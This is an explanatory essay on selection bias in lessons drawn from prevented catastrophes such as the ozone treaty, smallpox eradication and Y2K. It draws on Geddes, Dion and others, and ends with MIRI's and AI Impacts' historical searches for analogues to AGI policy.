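# Selection bias in lessons drawn from prevented catastrophes

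## What counts as a prevented catastrophe, and why study one?

A prevented catastrophe is a case in which people mobilized against a disaster they feared and the disaster did not happen, whatever the reason. To mobilize is to commit money, law or organized effort against a danger before it does its main harm. Treaties, vaccination campaigns and mass repairs of computer code all count. The definition also includes efforts against dangers that turned out to be imaginary, and cases where the disaster was avoided by luck. People study these cases to find out whether the efforts worked, so including only successful efforts would assume the answer.

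People study prevented catastrophes mostly to support arguments about present dangers. Someone who thinks a present danger deserves more money or stricter law will often cite an earlier one that societies dealt with.

### A lesson from five successes

Susan Solomon, an atmospheric chemist at MIT, has done this at book length. In 1986 she was the lead scientist on a team that went to Antarctica to find out why a hole had opened in the ozone layer, the part of the upper atmosphere that blocks harmful ultraviolet light. Her measurements helped show that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers then used in hairsprays, deodorants and refrigerators, caused the damage. *Solvable* (Solomon, 2024) covers the ozone story along with smog, lead, pesticides such as DDT, and the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which extended the ozone treaty to restrict a family of greenhouse gases. The last chapter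 applies the lessons to climate change.

Her main lesson is that environmental action succeeds when the threat is personal and perceptible and people believe that practical solutions exist. She calls these conditions the three Ps. The ozone hole was personal because a thinner ozone layer means more skin cancer, and perceptible because anyone could read the false-color images of it. One practical solution was switching from a spray to a stick deodorant, which was cheap and easy. She thinks climate change now meets all three conditions and that the world is "right on the cusp of success".

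Solomon's five cases all end well, and she wants readers to come away with hope. In MIT News' *What past environmental success can teach us about solving the climate crisis*, she says she picked ozone and smog because they were close to her own professional experience, Kigali because it shows things still get done in the 21st century, DDT because it had an enormous effect on the birth of the American environmental movement, and lead because she finds its story very moving.

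Many others argue the same way. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, said in his *Secretary-General's Message on the International Day for the Preservation of the Ozone* (2022) that humanity had averted a major health catastrophe. In a later message, *Marking International Day*, he said the ozone treaties should inspire hope of averting the worst of climate change. The World Economic Forum's *At the height of the Cold War, the US and Soviet Union* (2016) applies lessons from smallpox eradication to problems such as environmental degradation, and quotes William Foege, a veteran of the eradication campaign, as saying that it proves "global efforts are possible". Newsday argues that the year-2000 computer repairs show what happens when people in power listen to experts.

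These lessons are of different kinds, so evidence that supports one may do little to support another. Foege's is about what is possible, and a single success is enough to support it. Solomon's three Ps are a claim about causes, which has to hold across many cases, and her optimism about the climate is a forecast. Newsday's is about whom to believe when the danger is still ahead.

### Six cases

The same handful of cases comes up again and again in this literature.

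In 1985 the British Antarctic Survey reported an unexpected hole in the ozone layer above its station. Two years later governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol, which controls the production and use of CFCs and other ozone-destroying substances. Every country eventually signed it, according to the International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026). The hole still opens every year, and its size varies with the weather. WMO (2026), the UN's weather agency, counted the 2025 hole among the smallest in recent decades. NOAA (2026), its American counterpart, ranked the 2026 hole the seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring but still expected the layer to recover later this century.

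Smallpox killed an estimated 300 million people in the 20th century, as a participant in the eradication campaign recalls in the Atlanta Journal-Constitution. The World Health Organization declared it eradicated in 1980, and it is so far the only human disease to have been eradicated.

The year-2000 problem, or Y2K, came from programs that stored the year as two digits, so a computer could mistake 2000 for 1900. USC Dornsife's *Panic like it's 1999* gives $308 billion as the estimated worldwide cost of prevention. The date passed with only minor problems, and people have argued since about whether the repairs were the reason.

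In February 1975, about 140 people, most of them biologists, met at the Asilomar conference center in California to discuss recombinant DNA, then a new technique for splicing genes from one organism into another. Some of them feared that an altered microbe might escape and spread disease. The group agreed that most experiments could go ahead under safety rules that were stricter for riskier work, and that a few should wait. The feared epidemics did not happen.

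A year later an American soldier at Fort Dix, New Jersey, died of a swine influenza virus that health officials thought might resemble the deadly strain of 1918. President Gerald Ford announced a program to vaccinate the whole country. No pandemic came, and officials halted the program in December 1976 after reports that some of the more than 40 million people vaccinated had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis.

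The last case is that no state has used a nuclear weapon in war since the United States dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945.

These cases fit the category imperfectly. Smallpox had been killing people for centuries, so eradication cut short a catastrophe already under way. The ozone hole did open. The swine flu program injured some of the people it was meant to protect. In the nuclear case, there is no date on which anyone could declare the danger over.

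### Six ways to reach the same quiet

Suppose somebody warns of a disaster. The danger may be real, meaning it had a substantial chance of doing grave harm if nobody acted, or it may not. People may respond effectively, meaning well enough to stop a real danger of that kind, respond ineffectively, or not respond at all, which makes six combinations.

| Danger | Response | What people then observe | What it was |
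|---|---|---|---|
| Real | Effective | Nothing happens | Successful prevention |
| Real | Ineffective | Disaster, or nothing if luck holds | Failed prevention, or luck that looks like success |
| Real | None | Disaster, or nothing if luck holds | Missed warning, or luck |
| Not real | Effective | Nothing happens | False alarm, with a bill |
| Not real | Ineffective | Nothing happens | False alarm, with a bill |
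| Not real | None | Nothing happens | False alarm, soon forgotten |

A false alarm is a warning of a danger that later evidence shows did not exist. It differs from a real risk that happened not to materialize, although the two look identical at the time. A missed warning is a warning of a real danger that nobody acted on in time.

Every row can end without a disaster, and four always do. A partly different set of four fits the definition of a prevented catastrophe, because people mobilized and no disaster came: both kinds of response to an imaginary danger, an effective response to a real one, and an ineffective response to a real one when luck averted the disaster. Only the effective response to a real danger prevented anything.

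In the year-2000 case, the same uneventful night can fit several rows. John Koskinen, who chaired President Clinton's council on the problem, testified in early 2000 that he knew of nobody working on it who doubted that they had avoided "a major risk of systemic failure". Others concluded that the threat had been exaggerated, perhaps to guarantee programmers paid work, and pointed out that South Korea and Russia had done little and avoided serious trouble. The Conversation's *If you think the millennium bug was a hoax* reports that view and rejects it.

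The table simplifies by treating danger as a yes-or-no matter, whereas people deciding what to do face a probability. Before the event, what matters is whether the chance of the disaster, multiplied by the damage it would do, justifies the cost of prevention. Jonathan Wiener (2005), reviewing books on catastrophe by Richard Posner and Jared Diamond, argues that asking whether a risk is "real" is the wrong question at that stage. Money spent on a danger that never materialized may therefore still have been well spent, much as a year without a fire does not make the insurance premium a mistake.

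The table also treats the outcome as all or nothing, but prevention often works only in part. Rabonza and Lallemant write in *Shedding light on avoided disasters* that success in managing disasters means that "nothing happens", which makes it hard to recognize or reward. Their abstract distinguishes four ways a success can go unseen. It may be hidden inside a larger disaster, as when one strengthened school stands in a ruined town. It may be invisible because it worked. Its benefit may still lie in the future, if the earthquake that the builders prepared for has yet to come. Or chance may have produced an outcome that is weak evidence of how good the protection was. Their own examples are a program to strengthen schools in Nepal and a cyclone evacuation in India.

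### The preparedness paradox and Rose's prevention paradox

When the danger was real and the response worked, observers may see little damage and conclude that there was little to fear. Effective prevention removes the visible evidence that it was needed, which is known as the preparedness paradox. For example, when levees keep a district dry for years, people come to think of it as safe from floods, and developers build houses on the floodplain.

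The mistake can affect how people judge other dangers. Slate wrote that success against the year-2000 problem might make it harder to get action on global warming, because people remembered a fuss and then little going wrong. In 2022 the American commentator Matt Walsh pointed out that nobody talks about the ozone hole or acid rain any more, and suggested that neither had ever been worth worrying about.

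The phrase is older and has had other meanings. General Omar Bradley used it before a congressional subcommittee in 1949 to describe the problem that military preparedness costs enough to bankrupt a country, yet the army cannot do without it.

People often confuse the preparedness paradox with the prevention paradox, which the epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose described in 1981. Rose observed that most cases of a disease can occur among people at low risk, because there are so many more of them. In a hypothetical town of 100,000, suppose 1,000 people have a 10% risk of an illness and the other 99,000 have a 1% risk. The high-risk group produces about 100 cases and the low-risk group about 990, or roughly nine in ten. Down syndrome follows this pattern. The risk rises with the mother's age, but most children with the condition have younger mothers, because younger mothers have most of the children.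 To reduce the total number of cases, a health service may therefore have to treat many people who will each gain very little.

None of this involves a disaster that failed to appear. During the COVID-19 pandemic, though, commentators used Rose's term for people who doubted the need for restrictions because the predicted wave of deaths had not come. That doubt is an example of the preparedness paradox. A third, related idea is the self-defeating prophecy, a prediction that causes people to act so that it does not come true. In the Bible, Jonah announces the destruction of Nineveh, the inhabitants repent, and God spares the city. The preparedness paradox concerns the wrong conclusion people draw afterwards, as a Ninevite would by deciding that Jonah had made up the threat.

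### From danger to remembered case

A case goes through six steps before anyone learns from it: danger, warning, mobilization, action, outcome and remembrance. The ozone story has all of them. The danger was that ultraviolet light breaks CFC molecules apart, releasing chlorine that destroys ozone. The Antarctic report of 1985 was a warning, and it shocked the world, according to *Susan Solomon*, a profile by Reisz (2024) for *Times Higher Education*. During the mobilization, many American consumers gave up spray cans, which then accounted for about three-quarters of the market for these chemicals. Scientists took measurements in Antarctica, and specialists pooled what they knew in formal assessments for the negotiators. The action was the treaty and the phase-out that manufacturers completed under it.

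The ozone layer has been slow to recover. Scientists widely credit one of Solomon's papers, published in 2016, as the first to show signs of healing, almost three decades after the treaty. People remember the episode through World Ozone Day, every September 16, and through books like hers.

Most warnings do not get that far. The Center for Health Security (2022), a research group on biological threats, interviewed experts who had brought nuclear winter, bioterrorism and climate change to public attention. The influences it lists include political and cultural currents and abrupt crises, which a scientist with a warning does not control. Cases also drop out after a catastrophe has been prevented. The World Economic Forum piece describes the smallpox achievement as "fading from memory", and *Learning From Success, Not Catastrophe* (2022) notes that news and research after a disaster focus almost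 entirely on what went wrong. Solomon told Reisz that young people "just don't know that we've ever succeeded in solving major problems".

Four problems stand between such a history and a lesson, and they enter at different steps.

Most of the selection happens at remembrance, when an author looking for hope gathers cases that ended well. This is selection on the outcome, which means choosing cases because of how they ended, so the outcome to be explained does not vary. Some selection happens earlier, at mobilization, because a warning that led nobody to act leaves no campaign to write about.

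Hindsight bias is the tendency to judge an outcome as more foreseeable than it was, once it is known. It can distort later judgments of both the danger and the warning. When no disaster follows, the danger can seem to have been slight from the start, and a famous success can seem to have been certain. The smallpox campaigners, for example, did not know how to eradicate the disease when they began, according to *Confronting Emerging Infections* (1998), an article on the lessons of smallpox.

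Judging whether an action prevented a catastrophe requires a counterfactual, which is what would have happened had people not acted. Counterfactuals can't be observed. January 1, 2000 happened only once, after the Y2K repairs had been made. For ozone, chemists can at least calculate what the world would have looked like without the treaty. For nuclear war, it is hard to say even which action to remove from the history.

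Dangers on this scale are rare even at the first step, and every later step loses some of them. The few cases that remain are unlike one another. The six above involve a family of industrial gases, a virus that had circulated for centuries, a programming habit, a laboratory technique, a flu strain that barely spread, and a weapon. Anyone using them to learn about a seventh danger has to decide which of them it resembles, and that choice of reference class, the set of past cases used for comparison, can change the answer.

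## What goes wrong when only successes are studied?

Solomon arrived at her three Ps by asking what five environmental successes had in common. Political scientists have long studied revolutions, wars and economic booms the same way. In *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get* (1990), the political scientist Barbara Geddes checked whether three well-known arguments of this kind still held when she added cases that the original studies had left out.

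### Labor repression and economic growth

Scholars trying to explain why a few developing countries had grown so fast after 1960 usually studied Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico. All five governments tightly controlled unions and stopped most worker protest during the years of fastest growth. Many scholars concluded that suppressing labor helps an economy grow, and their reasons were plausible. Some argued that a controlled workforce attracts foreign investors, and others that export industries need cheap, skilled and disciplined workers.

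To find out whether slow-growing countries had also repressed labor, Geddes used State Department human rights reports to score each country from 1, where unions chose their own leaders and struck fairly freely, to 4, where the government banned or completely controlled unions, strikes were very rare, or workers faced severe violence. She compared the scores with World Bank figures on growth in income per person from 1960 to 1982. Her sample was Taiwan plus every developing country for which the Bank had data, except Communist states, rich oil exporters, very small countries and those that had spent more than a third of the period in civil war.

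In this sample, growth was very slightly lower where repression was higher, and differences in repression accounted for only about 7% of the variation in growth. Slow-growing countries repressed labor just as often as fast-growing ones.

A specialist on East Asia would instead have seen repression linked to faster growth. Across seven countries in the region, repression accounted for more than half of the variation in growth. But income per person in East Asia grew by an average of 5.2% a year, against 2.2% in Latin America and 1.0% in Africa, so choosing the region nearly amounted to choosing fast-growing countries. A researcher can select on the outcome without meaning to, by taking all the cases from a field where things have mostly gone well.

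Geddes argued that the link people had seen between repression and growth disappears once slow-growing countries are included. She did not claim to have shown that repression never helps growth. She compared only two variables, and a third might have hidden a real connection.

### Forty dangers

Suppose societies have faced 40 serious dangers and prevented 10 of them, and that a prominent scientist campaigned for action in 9 of those 10. A historian who studies only the 10 successes may well advise anyone worried about a new danger to recruit a prominent scientist as an advocate.

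Whether this is good advice depends on the 30 failures. Here are two worlds in which the successes are exactly the same.

| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Successes with an advocate | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Failures with an advocate | 27 of 30 | 3 of 30 |
| Success rate with an advocate | 9 of 36 (25%) | 9 of 12 (75%) |
| Success rate without an advocate | 1 of 4 (25%) | 1 of 28 (about 4%) |

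In World A, dangers with an advocate are prevented no more often than the base rate, how often an outcome occurs among all relevant cases (here 10 in 40). In World B, they are prevented at three times that rate. The historian has the same ten files in both worlds, so reading them more carefully won't help tell the worlds apart. The truth could even be the reverse of the advice. If all 30 failures had an advocate, the success rate with one would be 9 in 39, or 23%, and the only danger without one would have been prevented.

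Bayes' rule, a formula for working out one conditional probability from others, shows what the historian is missing. Read the upright bar as "given":

P(success | advocate) = P(advocate | success) × P(success) ÷ [P(advocate | success) × P(success) + P(advocate | failure) × P(failure)]

Studying only the successes gives P(advocate | success), which is 0.9. Finding the base rate, P(success), which is 0.25, also requires counting the failures, as does finding P(advocate | failure), which is 0.9 in World A and 0.1 in World B. Bayes' theorem then gives a P(success | advocate) of 0.225 ÷ (0.225 + 0.675), or 25%, in World A and 0.225 ÷ (0.225 + 0.075), or 75%, in World B.

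The same calculation is easier with odds. The likelihood ratio measures how much more probable a piece of evidence is under one hypothesis than under another. Here it is the share of successes with an advocate divided by the share of failures with one. In World B the ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.1, or 9, and multiplying starting odds of success of 1 to 3 by 9 gives odds of 3 to 1. In World A the ratio is 1, so the odds don't change.

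The number missing from the case for Solomon's three Ps is the share of unprevented dangers that were also personal, perceptible and practical to fix. If that share is high, the three Ps are a poor guide to which dangers people will deal with.

### War and revolution

In *States and Social Revolutions* (1979), Theda Skocpol studied the French, Russian and Chinese revolutions. She argued that pressure from abroad, such as defeat in war, pushes governments into reforms that the dominant class resists. If that class is strong enough, the elite splits, and peasants in self-governing villages take the opportunity to rebel. Skocpol tested parts of this argument against some countries that had no revolution, including Prussia and Japan, but Geddes objected that she had no such comparison for the claim about foreign threats.

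Geddes tested Skocpol's argument on nine Latin American countries that she judged to have the kind of villages and landowners the theory called for. She counted a country as threatened if it lost a war and also suffered an invasion or lost territory, and she allowed 20 years for a revolution to follow. Eight defeats qualified, but only one led to a revolution. Bolivia lost a war in 1935 and had its revolution in 1952. Two other revolutions, in Mexico in 1910 and Nicaragua in 1979, came without any such defeat. Geddes concluded that these cases cast doubt on the argument, though she did not think they settled the matter.

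These cases refute Skocpol's claim if it is that defeat always brings revolution, or that revolution never comes without defeat. But the claim may be only that defeat makes revolution more likely. Sekhon, in *Quality Meets Quantity*, calculated the rates from Geddes's table. The chance of revolution after a defeat was 1 in 8. To find the chance without a defeat, he had to estimate how many 20-year periods had passed with neither a defeat nor a revolution. A very conservative count of about 34 puts the chance at roughly 1 in 18, and a fuller count lowers it to about 1 in 34. Revolution was therefore at least twice as likely after a defeat, as Skocpol would expect.

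The table includes only three revolutions, so this is weak support, and Sekhon says it is not obvious how to judge whether the difference is statistically significant. He also agrees with Geddes about Skocpol's research design. Nobody could have calculated either rate from the French, Russian and Chinese revolutions alone.

Even a real difference in rates would not prove that defeat causes revolution. Sekhon points out that countries with weak governments may be more likely both to suffer an attack and to have a revolution. World B has the same problem. If prominent scientists prefer to campaign on problems that look solvable, dangers with an advocate will be averted more often even if the advocates achieve nothing.

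Collier and Mahoney (1996), in *Insights and Pitfalls*, object that Skocpol had limited her argument to wealthy, ambitious agrarian states that had never been colonies, explicitly excluding Mexico in 1910 and Bolivia in 1952. If revolutions have different causes in former colonies, Geddes's results have little bearing on France. Adding failures to a list of prevented catastrophes creates the same problem, since a failed campaign against a disease may be of little help in controlling an industrial gas.

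### When success comes in degrees

The historian with ten files treats success as a yes-or-no matter. Other researchers compare large successes with smaller ones, and then leaving out the failures causes a different error. Collier and Mahoney illustrate this with imaginary regional governments, asking how far "civicness", roughly how much citizens take part in public life, explains how well a government performs. Across all the regions, each extra point of civicness goes with 0.77 more points of performance. Among only the governments that score at least 120 out of 200 for performance, the figure drops to 0.18.

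The equation for the full set is performance = 15.5 + 0.77 × civicness. A region with a civicness score of 160 has a predicted performance of about 139, so it stays in the sample even if bad luck lowers its performance by 18 points. A region with a score of 60 has a predicted performance of only about 62, so it gets in only if something else, such as a rich economy, raises its performance by 58 points. The low-civicness regions that remain had unusual help from elsewhere, so they perform nearly as well as the others, and civicness seems hardly to matter.

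Suppose a researcher ranks successful campaigns by how quickly they worked and finds that the strength of the scientific evidence made little difference. The campaigns with weak evidence may have succeeded because they had another advantage, such as a cheap substitute for the harmful product. Across all campaigns, including the failures, the evidence might matter a great deal. Choosing cases by the suspected cause, here the strength of the evidence, does not shrink its estimated effect in this way, as long as the relationship is linear.

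The five fast-growing economies all repressed labor to a moderately high degree, and within the group repression was unrelated to growth. Geddes notes that a careless statistician would have concluded that repression did nothing for growth, while scholars looking for common features concluded that it helped. She thinks the five cases contain too little information to support either conclusion.

Collier and Mahoney use the flattening effect to criticize Geddes's own test. Leaving out slow growers should weaken the link between repression and growth, but the link was much stronger in East Asia than in the wider sample. They suspect that the result had more to do with which countries Geddes compared and how she scored them than with the omission of slow growers. In her data, Chile and Argentina are repressive countries that grew slowly, which counts against the theory. Collier and Mahoney think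 that powerful labor movements had helped bring on economic crises there, and that years of slow growth followed. On that reading, the two countries fit the theory, although Collier and Mahoney call their overall conclusion tentative.

Collier and Mahoney also describe a risk particular to case studies. Researchers who look closely at extreme successes are good at finding the special circumstances behind them, and may then assume that the same circumstances matter everywhere. Collier and Mahoney's example is Michael Porter's book on industrial competitiveness. Porter studied ten important trading nations, all competitive or quickly becoming so, and concluded that each nation faced unique issues. They think his choice of countries may have led him to this conclusion, because causes that make whole economies competitive would hardly have varied among the ten. Studying each country in more depth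 would not have solved this problem.

Collier and Mahoney think studying successes can still be useful. The flattening is expected on average, and when several causes are at work it is common but not certain. Adding cases helps only if the same causes operate in them. They also disagree with Gary King, Robert Keohane and Sidney Verba, who warn in their textbook *Designing Social Inquiry* (1994) that "nothing whatsoever can be learned" about the causes of an outcome without looking at cases where it differed. Collier and Mahoney reply that when little is known about an outcome, close study of one or two cases may be more productive than a broad survey by someone who never becomes familiar with any of the cases.

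### What successes can show without failures

Successes prove that something is possible, as smallpox eradication did for Foege, and studying them is a good way to get ideas about how prevention happens. Geddes calls such studies "ideal for digging into the details", but adds that they cannot test the theories they suggest.

Dion (2011), in *Evidência e Inferência em Estudos Comparados*, the Portuguese translation of a 1998 article, argues that Geddes's last point is too strong, because successes can test a claim about a necessary condition. A condition is necessary if the outcome cannot occur without it. To test the claim that societies never prevent a danger unless a prominent scientist campaigns about it, a researcher can collect successes and look for one that had no such scientist. The made-up example contains one, which refutes the claim in both World A and World B. The failures are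 irrelevant because the claim is only that an advocate is necessary, not that one is enough.

To test whether having an advocate is a sufficient condition, one that guarantees a catastrophe is prevented, a researcher has to collect every danger that had an advocate and check whether any still led to catastrophe.

Dion notes that several scholars Geddes criticized had written about necessary conditions. Frederic Deyo, for example, had called quiet unions a prerequisite for development in East Asia. If that was his claim, choosing fast-growing countries and checking whether they had kept labor quiet was the right way to test it.

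A run of successes that share a condition can also make it more believable that the condition is necessary, and Dion calculates how quickly. He starts with two hypotheses he treats as equally likely. Either the condition is necessary, so every success has it, or each success has a 50% chance of having it. A single success with the condition raises the probability of the first hypothesis from 50% to 67%. Four in a row raise it to 94%, and five raise it past 95%.

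Solomon's book has five cases, which would seem to support the three Ps if she had drawn her successes at random, as the calculation assumes. Dion warns that any method of choosing revolutions that is connected with charismatic leaders will spoil a test of whether revolutions need such leaders. Solomon picked ozone and smog because they were close to her own research, and scientists are likely to be prominent in such cases. Choices like hers are ordinary. Gisselquist writes in *Paired Comparison and Theory Development* that political scientists commonly admit to picking cases for largely practical reasons.

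The number of cases needed also depends on the 50% figure. If 90% of successes would have the condition even when it wasn't necessary, Dion's method would require nearly thirty successes, all with the condition, to reach the same confidence. Dion accepts that studies of a few cases cannot settle claims of that kind.

Historians can usually agree that a revolution took place, but a disaster that didn't happen may have been a false alarm. If the one danger without an advocate was a false alarm, nobody prevented anything, and the case can't show whether prevention needs an advocate. To count as a counterexample, the danger must have been real and the response must have stopped it.

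### Necessary but useless

A condition can pass Dion's test and still be worthless as advice. Oxygen was necessary for every prevented catastrophe, but trivially so, because it was present in every failure too. Other trivial conditions are harder to spot. If all ten successes in the made-up example had public funding, a historian might reasonably call funding essential. But if all 30 failures had it too, a danger with funding has a 10 in 40 chance of being prevented, which is just the base rate. If only 5 of the failures had it, the chance is 10 in 15, or 67%. Nobody succeeded without funding in either case, but a lack of funding was the usual obstacle only in the second.

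Failures have no bearing on whether a condition is necessary, but we need to study them to find out whether it matters much. This is a problem for Dion's defense, because people who look to past successes usually want to know what to do about a present danger, and a list of things that every society already has would give them little help.

The three Ps could become trivial if people define them loosely enough. Almost any danger is perceptible to someone by the time people campaign against it, and it is easy to say that a practical solution existed once somebody has found one. To test the three Ps, a researcher would have to define "perceptible" and "practical" in advance and score each danger using only what people knew before they solved it.

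### Risky technologies in the United States

*Averting Catastrophe* (1986), by Joseph Morone and Edward Woodhouse, is a good test of this defense because it is about why the United States had used so many risky civilian technologies without a catastrophe. It covers toxic chemicals, nuclear power, recombinant DNA, threats to the ozone layer and the greenhouse effect. Morone and Woodhouse credit much of the record to people taking precautions early, testing for hazards and learning from their mistakes.

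A record like this shows that a country can use dangerous technologies for decades without a catastrophe. It can also refute some claims about what safety requires. Manufacturers sold CFCs for decades before chemists suspected that they harmed the ozone layer. If the later restrictions on CFCs prevented a disaster, then a society can avoid disaster even when it uses a technology widely before understanding its dangers. The book also suggests a mechanism, early precautions combined with learning from error, which other researchers can look for elsewhere.

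It is much harder to show that this mechanism explains the good record. The outcome of the greenhouse effect was still unknown in the 1980s. Geddes warns that a conclusion can depend on the year a study stops, and a slow danger may look averted only because it is slow. Even for the other technologies, luck might partly explain why no catastrophe occurred.

Studying only successes leaves out the comparison with places where people also took precautions and a catastrophe happened anyway. A question about the United States excludes two obvious candidates. In 1984 gas from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and in 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in the Soviet Union. Limiting the question to one country with a good record has much the same effect as limiting a study of economic growth to East Asia.

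The Bhopal plant had safety systems, but several were out of service on the night of the leak. If taking precautions means installing such systems, Bhopal's owners took them too, and the explanation is nearly trivial. If it means keeping the systems running and fixing what inspectors find, American plants may have done better, and Morone and Woodhouse may be right. Finding out would require comparing the maintenance and inspection records of plants that had disasters with those of plants that didn't.

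## How do cases enter the record, and how could they be chosen better?

Books about disasters are an obvious source of failures to compare with successes. But people who collect failures also choose cases by their outcome, so their books can make societies look worse at preventing disasters than they are.

### Collections of ignored warnings

In 2001 the European Environment Agency published *Late Lessons from Early Warnings*, a set of case studies on hazards such as asbestos, benzene, overfishing and mad cow disease. The editors asked each contributor when the first credible scientific warning came and when regulators acted on it. The concluding chapter, *Twelve late lessons*, reports that the gap was often years or decades, and sometimes more than a century. Even after governments began to discuss precaution in the 1970s and 1980s, the editors found clear examples of it "relatively scarce".

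Some of the delays are hard to excuse. Veterinary scientists identified mad cow disease in Britain in 1986. The favored explanation at the time was that cattle had caught a related sheep disease, but nobody began experiments to test whether they could until 1996. Meanwhile, nobody was looking for evidence of harm, yet British officials kept reassuring people that there was none.

Cases like this show that a society can ignore a good warning for a very long time, but they can't be used to estimate how often this happens, because a hazard that regulators dealt with promptly would probably not have been chosen as a late lesson.

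Richard Clarke and R. P. Eddy chose their cases in a similar way for *Warnings* (2017). They studied people who correctly predicted disasters, including Hurricane Katrina and the Fukushima nuclear accident, but were ignored by the authorities. They call these people Cassandras, after the Trojan princess whose true prophecies nobody believed, and look for common features that might help readers recognize one today. But people who gave equally confident warnings and were wrong may share many of those features. The selection also leaves little room for warnings that worked. For example, the Onagawa nuclear plant was closer than Fukushima to the center of the 2011 earthquake, but came through the tsunami safely because its builders had put it on higher ground.

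In World A of the made-up example, advocates made no difference, but a historian who studied only the successes would still recommend recruiting one. A historian who studied only the failures would find 27 scientists who campaigned and lost, and might conclude that societies don't listen to scientists.

Selective recording also distorts the overall success rate, and the size of the error is easy to calculate:

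odds of success in the record = true odds × (chance that a success gets recorded ÷ chance that a failure does)

In the example, the true odds of prevention are 1 to 3, a rate of 25%. If authors are four times as likely to write about a success as about a failure, the odds in the record are 4 to 3, and societies seem to prevent 57% of dangers. If authors are four times as likely to write about a failure, the odds are 1 to 12, and societies seem to prevent about 8%. Missing cases don't bias the rate on average if successes and failures are equally likely to go missing.

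The ozone story appears in both kinds of collection. Solomon tells it as a success, while the European Environment Agency includes it among its late lessons. The facts are the same, but an author can measure the delay from different dates. Governments agreed on a treaty only two years after the Antarctic report of 1985, but thirteen years after chemists worked out, in 1974, how CFCs could destroy ozone. Manufacturers had been selling the chemicals for decades before that.

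### Technologies that people gave up

Some successes leave so little trace that they rarely get into any collection of cases. Matthijs Maas, who studies the governance of AI, argues in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022) that this has made people too pessimistic about whether societies can hold back a dangerous technology. People remember new weapons and failed treaties, but easily forget a weapon that was proposed but never built. The physicist Edward Teller, for example, had plans for a bomb that Maas says would have been 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up on "death dust", a weapon meant to scatter radioactive material.

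Maas has listed about 160 candidate cases of technologies that people delayed, abandoned or never built, though he says many need much more research. He suspects the published cases are an undercount. Some decisions left no public record, and in other cases people may wrongly assume the technology would never have worked.

One objection is that many of these technologies were unworkable or uneconomic. Maas includes electric cars, which had a large share of the American market in the 1900s, and attributes their decline to buyers who saw gasoline cars as more masculine and liked the idea of touring. But the batteries of the time gave electric cars a short range, which seems a likelier reason. Nuclear-powered aircraft were very expensive as well as dangerous.

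Maas accepts part of this. He says people apparently gave up in some cases because the technology looked unworkable, too costly or redundant, and in others because of political infighting. He finds genuine concern about risks, treaties, reputation or public pressure in only "a few cases". The French hovertrain, which Maas blames on conflicts of interest among officials, is not a prevented catastrophe. The figure of 160 is therefore weak evidence of how often fear of disaster stops a technology.

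One way to test whether a country gave up a technology out of restraint, rather than because it was a dead end, is to see whether other countries pursued it. The United States renounced biological weapons in 1969, when it had a working program, and Soviet scientists went on developing them for another two decades. The technology was clearly not a dead end, although American officials also doubted that the weapons had much military use. Restraint is much harder to identify when every country gave up at about the same time.

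Maas wrote the essay with advanced AI in mind, but he is cautious about comparing it with earlier technologies. He thinks restraint was easier when a technology took a long time to build and had no profitable uses along the way, or when a single institution controlled it, and that these conditions apply less to AI.

### Two searches with a stated method

Two organizations concerned with AI risk have tried to search history more systematically. In 2013 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit, asked the researcher Jonah Sinick how well policy-makers had handled events that resembled the future invention of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning machines with broad, human-like intelligence. MIRI promised in advance to publish the entire email exchange with only minor editing, so nobody could quietly drop a case whose lesson was unwelcome.

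According to MIRI's *How well will policy-makers handle AGI?*, a past case is informative if it largely shares these six features:

- The threat could become serious at a somewhat unpredictable time.
- The world has very little experience with it.
- A good outcome may require difficult global coordination.
- Preparing for it may take a lot of careful work in advance.
- Policy-makers have strong personal incentives to solve the problem.
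- Failure would be a global disaster, and success would benefit people worldwide.

Climate change was a poor match on incentives, because most of the harm will fall on poor people in poor countries. MIRI also thought its expected damage was much smaller than that from AGI. Geomagnetic storms, solar disturbances that can damage satellites and power grids, seemed too small a threat. The highest estimate Sinick found was $30 billion a year, or $1.5 trillion over 50 years, while the 2008 financial crisis cost Americans about $13 trillion. Smallpox was only a partial match, because it had existed for millennia and several countries had already eliminated it.

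The financial crisis seemed a closer match. Sinick thought that powerful people had been overconfident and neglected unlikely disasters, and that some risks went unaddressed because no agency was responsible for them. MIRI took this as "some small reason to be concerned" about how policy-makers would handle AGI.

MIRI called these initial findings and drew no confident conclusions from them. Sinick's account of the financial crisis came from a single book, by the economist Alan Blinder. Sinick thought leaders had also made many poor decisions in the Cuban missile crisis, but he called that conclusion a guess. His work on the ozone treaty was a summary of the first 100 pages of one book. MIRI said the treaty might be an example of surprisingly swift action, but left it for later study. Its lessons therefore came mostly from cases where leaders had done badly. Publishing the emails lets readers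 notice this imbalance but doesn't correct it. The financial crisis was also on the list because it happened, and a fair test of regulators would include crises they prevented.

*Preliminary survey of prescient actions* (2020), by the research group AI Impacts, covers more cases in less depth. The group was looking for people who had worked on a severe and complex problem decades ahead, without wide scientific concern, experience of similar problems or feedback on whether their efforts were working. It searched the internet, asked friends and colleagues, and offered a bounty for good leads. Rick Korzekwa then spent about 30 minutes on each of 20 leads and scored them from 0 to 10 on seven criteria. A high score meant a close match to what the group was looking for.

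| Criterion | Weight in the overall score |
|---|---|
| Many years ahead of the threat | 20 |
| Little feedback while developing a solution | 10 |
| Solution depended on a complex prediction | 5 |
| Novel threat | 3 |
| Severe threat | 2 |
| Little concern among scientists at large | 2 |
| Solution useful only against this threat | 2 |

The average overall score was 5.6. Antibiotic resistance scored highest, at 7.11, because Alexander Fleming had warned in his 1945 Nobel lecture that careless use of penicillin could make microbes resistant. The Y2K repairs scored 5.76. For comparison, Korzekwa also rated two cases that researchers had already studied in depth. The Asilomar meeting scored 5.70, and Leó Szilárd, a physicist who tried in the 1930s to keep nuclear discoveries from Nazi Germany, scored 7.24. AI Impacts found no clear example of what it was looking for among the 20 leads, but thought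 further study might show that six were examples.

The biggest difference between the cases and work on AI risk was that people in the cases could learn more as they went along. Officials preparing for Hurricane Katrina, for instance, could draw on experience with earlier hurricanes. AI Impacts suggests this may be because useful feedback is common, in which case people working on AI can expect some too, or because AI is an unusual problem.

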